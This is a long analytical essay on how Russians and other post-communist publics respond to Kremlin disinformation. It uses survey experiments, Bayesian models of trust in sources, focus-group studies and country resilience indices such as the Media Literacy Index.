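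Chapkovski and Schaub's *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?* used this method in Russia in the spring of 2022. Asked directly, 68 percent of online respondents said they supported the war, but the list estimate was 53 percent. This suggests that more than a fifth of the professed supporters were pretending and most were sincere. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), by Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about Putin's approval rating in early 2015. Its list estimates were about 80 percent, within 10 points of the answers to direct questions.

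With 1,500 people in each half and a typical spread in their answers, these estimates have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Longer lists may also lead people to undercount, which would exaggerate how much support is feigned. Frye and colleagues found signs of a small error of this kind when they tested lists on nonsensitive topics.

A list experiment about the war also can't show whether people believe what state television says about it. Someone might sincerely support the invasion out of patriotism and think the stories about Nazis are nonsense. Paying people for correct answers is a better way to measure factual belief, since it gives them a reason to set loyalty aside. In the United States, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments closed more than half of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions, so much of that gap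 probably reflected party loyalty rather than belief. When Shirikov paid Russians for correct answers in early 2022, the political bias in their answers persisted.

However, paying respondents for accurate answers does little to reduce fear, and list experiments reduce fear without giving respondents a reason to be accurate, so neither method fully resolves the skeptics' doubts. The Ukrainian election results avoid both problems. Voters cast secret ballots, and those near the border had no reason to fear the Russian government. Some of them still voted differently because of what they had seen on its television channels.

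### Kremlin claims in 2026

Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine partly by repeating an old claim that the country was oppressing its Russian speakers. Pivtorak, Zadyraka and colleagues, of the Ukrainian media monitor Detector Media, examined EUvsDisinfo, a European Union database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. Of 166 entries from 2016 to 2026 that alleged persecution of minorities, 76 concerned Russian speakers.

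GLOBSEC (2026), a Bratislava think tank, asked people in 14 countries about this claim in May 2026. The sample was 13,730 people, or about 980 per country, according to Teraz.sk's *Prieskum GLOBSEC: Koľko Slovákov chce povinnú vojenčinu a brániť vlasť* (2026). On average, 37 percent agreed that the alleged oppression justified the invasion, and 35 percent believed that Europe and the United States had provoked it.

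These averages include the United States, Britain, France and Germany, so they don't describe post-communist countries alone. Assuming each country has equal weight, the average for the other ten would be 41 percent if 27 percent of people in those four countries accepted the claim about Russian speakers, and 33 percent if 47 percent did. The ten also include Ukraine, whose people have obvious reasons to answer differently from everyone else.

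Agreeing with the Kremlin's claims did not always mean sympathizing with Russia. In the GLOBSEC survey, an average of 68 percent of people saw Russia as a threat to their country and 37 percent agreed with the claims, so at least 5 percent must have held both views, and the true overlap may be much larger. Support for military aid to Ukraine was weakest where the Kremlin's claims were most widespread, though people who oppose sending aid may also look for reasons to blame someone other than Russia for the war.

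Views of the war differ greatly between countries. *Na Slovensku viní z války Rusko 40 procent lidí, v Polsku 85* (Mahdalová, 2026) reports that 85 percent of Poles blame Russia for the war but only 40 percent of Slovaks do, and that about half of Slovaks accept the Kremlin's explanation. Yet only a fifth to a quarter of Slovaks want to leave the European Union and NATO, so people seem to accept Moscow's account of the war more readily than they act on it.

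More than half of Bulgarians in the GLOBSEC survey consider Russia's invasion of Ukraine justified, according to Mediapool.bg's *Над половината българи оправдават руската инвазия в Украйна* (2026). The Sofia Globe's *GLOBSEC report* (2026) adds that 51 percent call Russia a strategic partner and 35 percent call it a security threat. Bulgaria was the only country surveyed where a majority saw Russia as its most important partner.

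Mediapool.bg also reports that, of all the publics surveyed, Bulgarians had the least confidence that their election results are counted correctly. Their doubts about their own institutions have not made the country as a whole skeptical of Moscow. Many Bulgarians have long felt warmly toward Russia, whose army helped free the country from Ottoman rule in 1878, so they may be receptive to Kremlin propaganda for the same reason as the pro-Russian voters in Ukraine. But national figures can't show whether the Bulgarians who distrust their elections are also the ones who believe the Kremlin.

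## How does general distrust change the way people judge new information?

General distrust makes people slow to change their minds, whether the news is true or false. It protects them from a single lie, but it also stops them from learning much from an honest report, and it gives little protection when many sources repeat the same claim. People who trust no source also fall back on what they already believed, which may explain why many Bulgarians doubt their own election results but still accept the Kremlin's case for its war.

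### A distrustful listener

Suppose there are 100 possible stories, 50 of them true, and a source that tells the truth with probability q and otherwise reports a story whether or not it is true. If q is 0.8, the source reports all 50 true stories and 10 of the false ones, so 50 of its 60 reports, or 83 percent, are true. If q is 0.2, it reports the 50 true stories and 40 false ones, so only 50 of its 90 reports, or 56 percent, are true.

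Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the same answer for any starting point. If p is how likely a listener thought the story was before hearing it, then afterward:

belief = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The numerator is the chance that the story is true, in which case the source reports it. The denominator adds the chance that the story is false and the source reports it anyway. A listener who starts out 50 percent sure the story is true and assumes a q of 0.2 moves only to 56 percent. This happens whether the story is true or false, because the listener can't tell the difference.

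Staying put can be dangerous. Suppose people in a river town think there is a 10 percent chance of a flood tonight, and then the authorities issue a warning. People who assume a q of 0.95 now put the risk at 69 percent and will probably leave, while those who assume a q of 0.2 put it at 12 percent and will probably stay home.

Generalized distrust also leads people to ignore differences in reliability between sources. If one newspaper has a q of 0.8 and another has a q of 0.2, a reader who knows this will believe the first paper's stories much more readily, but a reader who assigns 0.2 to both will believe their stories equally. In signal detection terms, the second reader has a stricter cutoff and also a lower d′, because they ignore a good clue to which stories are true.

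### Ten sources, or one source ten times

Each report from an independent source multiplies the odds that a story is true by 1 / (1 − q). If q is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.25, so one report raises a listener's belief only from 50 percent to 56 percent. Ten reports from independent sources with the same q multiply the odds by about 9.3 and raise belief from 50 percent to 90 percent. But if the listener knows that all ten reports come from the same source, the last nine add nothing, and belief stays at 56 percent.

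| Trust in each source (q) | After one report | After ten, taken as independent | After ten, known to be one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83% | over 99% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 90% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 63% | 51% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Distrust alone therefore does not protect against mass repetition. Eight sources that a listener barely trusts outweigh one that the listener trusts a good deal. Only a listener who gives the sources no credit is unaffected, and that listener can't learn anything from them either. AI-generated accounts could be far more numerous. A hundred accounts with a q of just 0.05 would raise belief above 99 percent if the listener took them for a hundred separate people.

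Suspecting a common origin helps much more. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that the ten reports all come from one place ends up 69 percent confident instead of 90, without thinking any worse of the sources' honesty. Russians who took false stories as confirmed because they found them in several state outlets did not suspect a common origin.

The formula leaves out that people get bored, forget who said what, and rarely assign a number to anyone's honesty. It also holds q fixed, although a government can choose its messages with the audience's suspicion in mind. The political scientist Carlo Horz treated the subject formally in *Propaganda and Skepticism* (2021). In an earlier essay in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018), he distinguished informational from non-informational propaganda. The formula covers only messages that work as evidence about the world, so it doesn't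 explain the effect of a military parade that makes people proud or afraid.

People also tend to be more trusting than they should be under the formula. *Propaganda and Credulity* (Little, 2017) cites laboratory experiments in which people believed others even when those others had an obvious reason to mislead them. If the same is true of news, someone who claims to trust a channel at 0.2 may respond to it as if their trust were higher.

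### Distrusting the messenger, keeping the message

Szostek (2018) interviewed university students in Russia for *News media repertoires and strategic narrative reception*. The students often reproduced state television's overall story when they talked about international affairs, even though they called state television propagandistic and said they watched little of it. They also combined many sources, including foreign websites and the accounts of ordinary people online, to work out what was "really" going on.

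According to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2016), the students complained that foreign powers ignored Russia's interests and imposed their values on other countries, and they often saw Europe as subordinate to the United States. The summary calls this "believing the message while disbelieving the messenger."

One explanation is that the students' sources were less independent than they looked. State television influenced what supposed eyewitnesses wrote on the forums and blogs that some students preferred, and the government also spread its story covertly through bots and paid commenters. A student who read ten blogs instead of watching television could still have been getting the same source's account from all of them.

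Another explanation is that the students had absorbed the story long before they began to distrust the channel. If a student already thinks it 70 percent likely that the West is trying to weaken Russia, a supporting report from a source with a q of 0.2 raises that only to about 74 percent, and a contrary report from an equally distrusted source doesn't lower it much. In this way, distrust preserves whatever people believed first. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and some students may have reached the government's view on their own. Much of the story is also opinion, so agreeing with it is not the same as believing a false report.

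Rural Russians have a similar habit but put less effort into it. Petrova, in *News Consumption in Rural Area*, found that villagers said they distrusted the news but kept consuming it and did not try to verify it. They relied instead on what she calls "pragmatic trust," a mixture of intuition and rules of thumb. One rule was whether they had heard the information repeatedly. The calculation above suggests that this is among the worst rules they could choose. They also considered whether the news matched what they saw around them, which is a better test where it applies.

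Russian speakers in the Baltic states put more effort into checking political news. *Navigating Conflicts through the Media* describes audiences who distrust this news and compensate for the media's failings by searching different outlets. It traces this self-reliance to Soviet times, which fits the learned-skill hypothesis better than most of the other evidence. But as the Russian students showed, a lasting habit of searching doesn't necessarily make people good at finding accurate information.

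*Can Russians Learn to Recognize Propaganda?* (Shirikov and Syunyaev, 2024) reports that many Russians genuinely trust state outlets. It is worth studying why distrustful people repeat the official story, but more Russians may repeat it because they trust the people telling it.

### How viewers judge a story on a channel they distrust

The 56 Russians in Alyukov's *Harnessing Distrust* judged a story by its source, as the formula assumes, but also by what they saw on the screen. In eight focus groups in St. Petersburg and Moscow in 2016 and 2017, they watched and discussed three Channel One reports about Ukraine. Alyukov sorted their remarks by the shortcut each speaker used to decide whether a story was credible.

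Some viewers relied on authority, reasoning that a state channel must answer for what it broadcasts or that the journalists sounded professional. Others looked for authenticity and trusted a story if it showed ordinary people with no apparent political motive. The most common shortcut was to look for signs that someone was trying to persuade them, such as dramatic music or loaded words. One viewer distrusted repetition, saying of the government's stock phrases, "When I see that they are repeating, I don't believe this information."

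Alyukov expected personal experience to make people more critical, and viewers who drew on their own lives were indeed less likely to accept a story on the channel's authority. One dismissed the official unemployment rate of 2 or 3 percent as ridiculous and put the real rate at 25 percent. But viewers who drew on experience were also more likely to find a story authentic and less likely to look for manipulation. A badly paid participant believed a report about protesters in eastern Ukraine because the protesters also wanted better pay. State television had presented the conflict as one between scheming politicians in Kyiv and ordinary people with everyday worries, so people who despised politicians had a reason to believe it.

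Viewers could also draw opposite conclusions from the same footage. A critic of the government thought the tears of people under shelling were there to manipulate the audience, while a government supporter took them as proof of sincerity. Both reasoned about how television works, and each reached the conclusion that suited their politics.

Many participants reached no conclusion. Of the 47 people Alyukov could classify, 26 were mostly apathetic. They distrusted both the government and the opposition and thought ordinary people couldn't understand politics. They drew on personal experience more than the other participants did, but it didn't help them decide. One woman, originally from Kharkiv, often visited relatives in Ukraine and heard accounts that contradicted Russian television. She said she no longer knew what was true and what was propaganda.

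The groups were small, and two researchers who sorted the remarks independently agreed only moderately well, so the study is better evidence of how people reason than of how common that reasoning is. It does show why a low q does not fully describe a distrustful viewer, who may distrust the channel completely and still find the story convincing.

### Accusations of "fake news"

After a Russian-made missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian officials and state media blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet and then a Ukrainian missile crew, accounts that could not both be true. Lies that persuade few people might still help a government if they damage the reputation of everyone else who reports the news. Little, writing in the same newsletter as Horz, likewise argued that lies can be widespread even when they persuade few people.

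The formula shows how this could work. Suppose a listener assigns an independent newspaper a q of 0.5, so that one of its reports raises belief from 50 to 67 percent. The listener then catches state television in a crude lie. A skeptic lowers q only for state television. A cynic decides that all journalists are the same and also lowers the newspaper's q to 0.1, so its report raises belief only to 53 percent. The lie has made the newspaper less informative to the cynic, even though the cynic didn't believe it.

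Russian authorities also attack critical reports directly, through websites and Telegram channels that imitate independent fact-checkers. In *It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth*, Zavadskaya and Alyukov tested the effect on 2,949 Russians in autumn 2023. Each person read a realistic post from an invented Telegram channel about either a missile attack in Ukraine or inflation in Russia, slanted for or against the government. Some then read a second post from the opposite side that called the first fake.

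The accusations lowered a story's credibility whichever side made them. The average drop was 0.25 points, and the typical story scored about 2.5 out of 4. The largest drop, 0.47 points, came when a pro-government post said a report blaming Russia for the missile attack was false. Accusations about inflation were not clearly less effective on average than those about the war, even though people could presumably check prices for themselves in the shops.

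The accusations didn't lower people's overall trust in the media, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that catching one source in a lie discredits the others. A single post may not be enough to change an attitude formed over years. In a separate Russian survey that Zavadskaya and Alyukov analyzed, general warnings about disinformation did lower trust in the media.

People in the experiment who saw both posts were also more likely to agree that the war was too complicated to say who was to blame. The average change was small, 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2. It was 0.36 points among people critical of Putin, with no clear change among supporters and the undecided. King's College London's *'Fake news' a powerful propaganda tool for authoritarian leaders* (2024) quoted the researchers as calling the effect of such accusations "strong and significant," but these figures are more modest.

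Confusion alone would not produce this pattern. If a report and an accusation from equally trusted sources cancel out, everyone should return to what they thought before, and the undecided should be the easiest to confuse. Zavadskaya and Alyukov tentatively suggest that uncertainty gave critics an excuse, because saying that nobody knows the whole truth is easier than blaming one's own government in wartime, which is dangerous and can feel disloyal. They cite the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, who described something similar among critics of the Syrian government during the country's civil war. The experiment did not measure people's motives, so this remains a plausible guess. Critics also responded this way to honest-looking debunking of pro-government stories, not only to the government's own accusations.

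### Giving up on finding out

Arendt thought this kind of withdrawal was the main harm of constant lying. In the interview where she said such lying leaves people believing nothing, she added that they then lose the ability to act, think and judge, and that a government can do what it likes with them. Her essay *Truth and Politics* (1967) similarly argues that when rulers replace fact with lies, people lose their sense of direction in the real world rather than coming to accept the lies as truth.

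Hannah Arendt did not think that believing nothing made people hard to fool. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* she described a public ready to "believe everything and nothing" at once. The formula also allows this combination, since a listener who gives every source a q of 0.2 is barely moved by any one of them but is 90 percent convinced after ten. Arendt was generalizing from history, however, and had no surveys showing how many people had reached this state.

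Psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier described a similar kind of surrender, which they called learned helplessness. In experiments in the 1960s, dogs that had received electric shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided by jumping over a low barrier. Nisbet and Kamenchuk applied the idea to information in *Russian News Media, Digital Media, Informational Learned Helplessness*. Someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to work out what is true may stop trying, even when they could find the answer.

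Their survey of Russians examined this helplessness and people's use of news and digital media as possible reasons for believing misinformation about COVID-19. Northwestern University's CCPP, the research center both are affiliated with, says the findings help explain why so many Russians hesitated to be vaccinated. But a survey cannot show whether the helplessness or the false beliefs came first. People may believe false claims because they have given up on checking, or they may feel helpless because what they believe contradicts what doctors tell them.

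Kim, Kenski and Jones-Jang (2026), in *The Irony of Sophisticated Citizens and Misinformation*, questioned Americans before and after the 2020 presidential election. Getting news from social media made people feel that they were seeing a lot of misinformation, which made them more cynical about politics. This also happened to the "sophisticated citizens" of the title, people who enjoy effortful thinking and might seem the best prepared for misinformation. The effect depends on how much misinformation people *think* they see, which can be a great deal. *Mistakenly misinformed or intentionally deceived?* (2024) found that news users across 19 countries were likely to regard information about the war in Ukraine as false.

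Some people respond by avoiding the news, as most Bulgarians do at least sometimes. This spares them any falsehoods in the news, but they still hear rumors from friends and social media and may miss the corrections. Suppose ten seemingly independent accounts have brought a person to 90 percent belief in a false story. A denial from a source with a q of 0.8 lowers that to 65 percent, and a second one lowers it to 27 percent. Someone who avoids the news hears neither denial and stays at 90 percent. Someone who hears one denial but gives its source a q of 0.2 drops only to 88 percent, so distrusting the news has nearly the same result as avoiding it.

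### Does distrust lead people to believe false claims?

The effect depends on the kind of distrust. In the 19-country survey about two false Kremlin claims, Zilinsky and colleagues found that conspiracy thinking mattered far more than political cynicism in whether people believed the claims. When the researchers looked at cynicism alone, the most cynical people rated the claims 0.83 points more believable on a five-point scale than the least cynical. That difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for media use, personal characteristics and conspiracy thinking, largely because many cynics were also conspiracy thinkers.

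The questions that measured conspiracy thinking show why it differs from cynicism. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places." Someone who thinks this way already finds secret plots likely, and so starts with a higher p for a claim such as that the United States funds biological weapons research in Ukraine. A cynic can think that every politician is a liar without having any view on that claim. At a q of 0.2, someone who starts at 20 percent ends at 24 percent, and someone who starts at 70 percent ends at 74 percent. They distrust the source equally, and nearly all of the difference between their final beliefs existed before they heard the claim.

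If a general outlook lies behind these beliefs, people who believe one falsehood should also be more likely to believe unrelated ones. Grygarová, Havlík and colleagues (2025) found this pattern among Czechs in *Beliefs in Misinformation About COVID-19 and the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*. People who believed false claims about the virus were also more likely to believe false claims about the war.

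Causation may run the other way, as Zilinsky and colleagues acknowledge. Repeated exposure to false stories about secret plots may turn people into conspiracy thinkers, and because they questioned each person only once, they can't show which came first. They also tested only two false claims, both alleging hidden wrongdoing. Conspiracy thinking might matter less for other kinds of falsehood, such as one about the price of bread.

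### When distrust is reasonable

Distrust is the correct response to a dishonest newspaper, even though it has mostly looked like a handicap so far. If a newspaper's true q is 0.2, a reader who assumes it is 0.8 will be 83 percent sure of stories that are true only 56 percent of the time. If the true q is 0.8 and the reader assumes 0.2, they will be 56 percent sure of stories that are true 83 percent of the time. The two errors are the same size, so which one a country should worry about more depends on how honest its newspapers and broadcasters are.

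In most countries in the 19-country survey, people who often watched television news were less likely to believe the Kremlin's claims, but in Serbia and Romania they were more likely to. The survey does not show that television caused either pattern, but advice to trust television news would probably have been more helpful in Denmark than in Serbia.

Suspicion can even make it reasonable to move in the opposite direction from a message. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) examines why some voters like a candidate more after hearing something bad about them. Psychologists often say these voters are protecting their existing opinions. The paper shows that a rational voter could react the same way, if the voter knew that the source had opposite political aims and had designed its message for people who would trust it.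 The Ukrainians who turned away from pro-Russian candidates after receiving Russian television may have been reasoning this way, though anger would explain their votes equally well.

Distrust that was reasonable under one set of editors can persist after they leave, and how long it lasts depends on whether people check new stories. Suppose a newspaper's q rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after a change of government, and a longtime reader sees only a 10 percent chance that it has improved. Each checked story that turns out true multiplies the odds of improvement by 1.5, and each false one multiplies them by 0.375. After 20 checks, 17 of them true, the reader is about 85 percent sure that the paper has improved, while a reader who stopped checking or stopped buying the paper still sees a 10 percent chance.

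## Why do some post-communist countries withstand disinformation better than others?

A communist past does not determine how well a country withstands disinformation. Estonians and Bulgarians lived under communist rule for about the same length of time, yet Estonia now has one of Europe's freest presses and some of its best school results, while Bulgarians accept the Kremlin's case for its war more readily than any other public that GLOBSEC surveyed in 2026. Czechs and Slovaks shared a state throughout the communist period but differ widely in their views of Russia. Press freedom, schools, politicians and old feelings about Russia probably all contribute. It is hard to say how much each matters, because most country rankings measure conditions that ought to help people reject falsehoods, not whether people reject them.

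### What the Media Literacy Index measures

Open Society Institute – Sofia scores 41 European countries from 0 to 100 on its Media Literacy Index. Press freedom makes up 40 percent of the score, split equally between ratings by Reporters Without Borders and by Freedom House, an American democracy watchdog. Education makes up 45 percent, with 30 from reading results in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and 5 each from PISA science, PISA mathematics and university enrollment. Trust in other people makes up 10 percent, and a United Nations measure of online political participation makes up the last 5.

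The table shows some of the 2026 results alongside answers to a question from the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), a survey conducted that March and April.

| | Rank (of 41) | Score | Say they find disinformation easy to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 6 | 69 | 54% |
| Czechia | 13 | 59 | 56% |
| Lithuania | 15 | 58 | 72% |
| Poland | 20 | 54 | 53% |
| Slovakia | 25 | 47 | 72% |
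| Hungary | 27 | 43 | 70% |
| Bulgaria | 34 | 32 | 60% |
| Georgia | 38 | 20 | 77% |

Again leaving out Germany, the 20 post-communist countries average 40 points and the 20 that were never communist average 57. But scores vary more among the post-communist countries, from 16 in Kosovo to 69 in Estonia, than among the others, from 30 in Turkey to 71 in Denmark. If a communist past determined a country's score, the post-communist scores should be closer together.

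However, the index can't show that Estonians are harder to fool than Bulgarians. Of the 37 points between the two countries, about 15 come from press freedom and 14 from the reading scores of 15-year-olds. Those scores don't cover older adults, and the index doesn't test whether people of any age can recognize a forged document. Open Society Institute – Sofia describes its indicators as predictors of media literacy. It chose them because it expected free media and good schools to protect people, so the ranking isn't evidence that they do.

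Some of the inputs are also odd. Freedom House stopped publishing its press rating after 2017, so a fifth of the score rests on data that is nearly a decade old. Greece gets full marks for university enrollment because its official rate is 167 percent, while Luxembourg gets zero. Montenegro gained 12 points between the 2023 and 2026 editions, but its people are very unlikely to have become that much better at spotting lies in three years.

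The 19-country survey about the war in Ukraine partly tests the index, because it asked people to judge claims. Greece scored lowest in the survey and Switzerland highest, and they are also far apart on the index, at 37 and 66. But the gap between their survey scores was small, and Czechia and Serbia both scored between them despite being 24 points apart on the index. If the index does predict how well people judge claims, it greatly exaggerates the differences between countries.

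People's confidence in their own judgment is no better a guide. Georgians are the most confident of the eight populations in the table and rank last, but Finns, who rank second of the 41, are nearly as confident (74 percent).

### Are people who like Russia deceived?

A ranking of predictors would be more convincing if it matched what people believe. Mahdalová compared the index with the spring 2026 Eurobarometer, in which 46 percent of Bulgarians, 27 percent of Slovaks and 15 percent of Czechs had a favorable view of Russia. This is the order the index would predict. The EU average was 14 percent, according to The Baltic Times' *Eurobarometer*, close to the Czech figure and well below the Bulgarian one.

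Open Society Institute – Sofia found a similar pattern in an earlier Eurobarometer, which asked whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened the respondent's own country. People in low-scoring countries were generally less worried, except in Georgia, Albania and Kosovo, where worry was high. Georgia fought a war with Russia in 2008 and Russian troops still occupy part of it, so Georgians could recognize the danger from experience, even without good reading scores.

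But people can like Russia without holding false beliefs. A Bulgarian, for example, can be grateful for the liberation of 1878 and still know who invaded Ukraine. According to GLOBSEC's report, quoted by The Sofia Globe, pro-Russian parties have reinforced that gratitude by winning elections and opposing weapons for Ukraine. Party loyalty matters in other countries too, where Pew Research Center (2026) found that supporters of right-wing populist parties were more likely to view Russia and Putin positively.

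Money is another reason. Across the GLOBSEC countries, 49 percent would let their country buy Russian energy if costs ran high, but the figure was 75 percent in Bulgaria, 66 percent in Hungary and 63 percent in Slovakia. Wanting cheaper gas doesn't necessarily mean that someone has been deceived. Carnegie Politika (2026) similarly attributes the region's government contacts with Russia, such as Slovak prime minister Robert Fico's meeting with Putin in Moscow in May 2026, to pragmatism rather than agreement with Russia's wider aims.

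Questions about the war measure deception more closely, but still imperfectly. In the GLOBSEC survey, 65 percent of Bulgarians agreed that repression of Russian speakers was sufficient justification for the invasion, and 58 percent agreed that Europeans and Americans had provoked Russia and were responsible for the war. Yet 51 percent held Russia responsible, so at least 16 percent must have thought both that Russia was responsible and that its invasion was justified. The statement about Russian speakers combines a factual claim with a moral judgment, and people who agreed with it may have accepted either or both. HarrisX (2026), which ran the survey, also used online panels, which miss people who are not online.

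Surveys that ask people how much disinformation they encounter are an unreliable measure of exposure, because people who believe a false claim don't count it as disinformation. Only 61 percent of Bulgarians told the Eurobarometer that they often came across disinformation, the third-lowest figure in the EU, but Bulgaria is unlikely to have less of it than most of Europe.

### Czechs and Slovaks

Czechs and Slovaks make the best comparison in the region, because they heard the same party's propaganda and saw the same Soviet-led armies invade in 1968. Their views of Russia now differ widely, and communist propaganda alone can't explain the gap. In a 2023 GLOBSEC survey that Mahdalová cites, 71 percent of Czechs blamed Russia for the war in Ukraine, but only 40 percent of Slovaks did. ta3's *Slováci chcú európsku armádu, no sami bojovať nechcú* (2026) reports that 38 percent of Slovaks called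 Russia a key strategic partner that year, while 23 percent said this of the United States, the lowest figure for the United States in any country surveyed.

By their own account, Slovaks are at least as alert to disinformation as Czechs. In the Eurobarometer, 84 percent of Slovaks said they often came across it, compared with 65 percent of Czechs. Nearly all Slovaks (94 percent) called its rapid spread a major problem for democracy, compared with 64 percent of Czechs, the lowest share in the EU. But Slovaks who agree about the danger may still disagree about who is lying, since supporters and critics of Russia may each have had the other side's news in mind.

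Slovaks do see more pro-Russian material. The NATO StratCom COE, a research center in Riga, studied social media posts about defense in Slovakia and Czechia. It found many more anti-Western accounts in Slovakia, and these drew more reactions, shares and comments than Slovakia's pro-Western accounts or any accounts in Czechia. This could be a cause or a result of Slovak attitudes, since people share what they already agree with.

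Martin Sklenár, a former Slovak defense minister, thinks the availability of certain outlets affects support for Russia's account. He told Euromaidan Press (2025) that support fell when those outlets disappeared and recovered when they returned. But Slovakia blocked several pro-Russian websites soon after the full-scale invasion began, so support may have fallen because people were shocked by the invasion and recovered as the shock wore off. Separating the two explanations would require comparing regular readers of the blocked sites with similar people who never read them.

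Sklenár also found it incomprehensible that Slovaks would forget the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. He said Russian messaging had shifted its focus to 1945, when the Red Army drove out the Germans. Which of these events Slovaks think of first depends partly on who is reminding them.

### Seven conditions for resilience

The communication scholars Edda Humprecht, Frank Esser and Peter Van Aelst published a more explicit theory of why countries differ in 2020. They compared 18 established Western democracies on seven factors, two of them political, three to do with the media and two economic:

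| Factor | Effect on resilience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Populist politics | Lowers it | Politicians attack journalists and experts as part of a corrupt elite |
| Polarization | Lowers it | People readily believe bad news about the other side |
| Trust in the news media | Raises it | People have less reason to turn to dubious sources |
| Strong public broadcasting | Raises it | Everyone has a dependable source to check against |
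| Shared audiences | Raises it | Most people hear the same facts and corrections |
| A large market | Lowers it | False stories can earn more from advertising |
| Social media use for news | Lowers it | Claims spread without passing an editor |

Researchers score each country on a common scale by how far it is above or below average on each factor, then add up the scores. Northern and Western European countries and Canada did well. Southern Europe was more polarized, and the United States was unlike the others, with low trust and a divided, fragmented audience.

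Only about a million people speak Estonian, so a swindler could earn little by writing false stories for them. This gave Estonian speakers some protection, but AI translation removes much of it by making it cheap to produce stories in any language. Estonia's Russian speakers never had this protection, because their language market is one of the largest in Europe.

*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* applied the framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Czechia, Poland and Slovakia ranked in the third quarter of the European countries compared, and Hungary in the last. Poland had the highest trust in the media of the four, even though independent journalism had declined more there than in Czechia or Slovakia. Poles who trusted the state broadcaster while the governing party controlled it still raised Poland's resilience score.

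To correct this, the study added measures of media capture (politicians' control over the press) and of how active civil society is. Trust then counts in a country's favor only where politicians have not captured the media. With these changes, Slovakia ranked as the most resilient of the four countries and Hungary as the least.

Slovakia's top ranking is surprising because the Media Literacy Index puts it behind Czechia and Poland, and Slovaks are among the most willing in the region to accept the Kremlin's claims. It may rank so high partly because the framework covers all kinds of disinformation, including a government's own, and Slovak politicians had captured less of the media than politicians in Poland and Hungary. Conditions can also change quickly, as they did when Fico's government purged Slovakia's public broadcaster after the 2023 election.

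The framework also leaves out whether the public already sympathizes with the source. Russian television in Ukraine persuaded people who leaned toward Russia and repelled many who did not. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* notes that warm feelings toward Russia and other Slavic nations make it harder for Slovaks to recognize Russian disinformation, but none of its nine indicators measures them.

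### What experts think has changed

In *Disinformation Resilience Index in Central and Eastern Europe in 2024*, Laputska and Yeliseyeu (2024) asked at least ten specialists in each of ten countries, drawn from journalists, researchers, officials and activists, to answer ten questions on a scale from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The questions covered society (such as the popularity of Russian media), laws and institutions, and the media and online activists. The index includes the same four Central European countries plus Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, but not the Baltic states.

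In earlier editions, experts rated their own country's resilience by local standards, so countries with quite different levels of resilience received nearly the same score. For the 2024 edition, experts therefore assessed only what had changed since 2021. Ukraine ranked first for media and for laws and institutions, and second for society. Slovakia, Hungary and Belarus took the last three places for both society and laws. Across all ten countries, progress was negligible.

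A ranking of changes is easy to misread. Azerbaijan, whose government jails journalists, ranked above Czechia in all three areas. This was possible because a country that starts low has more room to improve, and because most of the questions were about pro-Kremlin disinformation rather than the government's own. Each country's average also comes from only ten experts, so if one of them changes an answer by a single point, the average on that question moves by 0.1.

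### Estonia and Lithuania

The Baltic states had early reasons to take disinformation seriously. In 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, and riots broke out amid false Russian reports that the authorities were destroying it. Cyberattacks on banks and news sites followed.

Estonia responded largely through schools and public broadcasting. Secondary students take a compulsory course on media and manipulation. In 2015 the public broadcaster launched ETV+, a Russian-language channel, to give Russian speakers a local alternative to Moscow's television. Volunteers from the Estonian Defence League, a part-time defense force, also run Propastop, a blog that exposes hostile propaganda.

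Lithuania was quicker to restrict broadcasters. From 2014 it suspended individual Russian channels for months at a time. In February 2022 both countries took Russian state channels off the air. Lithuanian volunteers who call themselves "elves" have answered and reported pro-Kremlin trolls online since 2014. Journalists at Delfi, a large news site, helped set up Debunk, which uses software to flag suspicious articles for people to check.

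In February 2017, soon after German troops arrived in Lithuania on a NATO mission, an email to the speaker of parliament alleged that German soldiers had raped a teenage girl. Police found no victim, and officials publicly rejected the story within days. This is a good example of a fast response, but we can't tell from it how many Lithuanians would have believed the story if officials had responded slowly.

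The evidence that any of these measures made people more resilient is weak. Both countries introduced most of them nationwide, which left no comparison group, and the invasion of Ukraine changed opinion at the same time as the ban on Russian channels. Estonia's high reading scores may reflect good schooling in general, and a course for teenagers can't explain how older people judge the news. Fact-checkers can count the false stories they expose, but that count doesn't measure the effect on readers.

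Estonia and Lithuania are even harder to compare with each other, or with the rest of the region, because of their minorities. More than a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, while ethnic Russians make up about 5 percent of Lithuania's population. Lithuania offered citizenship to nearly all its residents at independence, but Estonia required people who had moved there under Soviet rule, and their descendants, to apply and learn Estonian, which left many without a vote in national elections.

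Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of two countries 10 percent of the majority and 40 percent of Russian speakers accept a Kremlin claim. If Russian speakers are 28 percent of the first country's population and 5 percent of the second's, the national figures will be about 18 percent and 12 percent. The second country looks more resilient, although neither group there is harder to persuade than the same group in the first. A fair comparison would separate people by language and also by news source, since Russian speakers who watch ETV+ get different information from those who watch Moscow's channels by satellite.

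### Does an outside threat unite opinion?

Perhaps none of these programs matters much, and Estonians, Lithuanians and Poles reject Russian claims because they fear Russia. In the GLOBSEC survey, 42 percent of people in countries that border Russia or Belarus said Ukraine should be ready to give up territory for a lasting peace, compared with 59 percent in the other countries surveyed. Ukraine is presumably in the first group and lowers its average. But even if only 25 percent of Ukrainians agreed, the other four countries would average about 46 percent, still well below 59.

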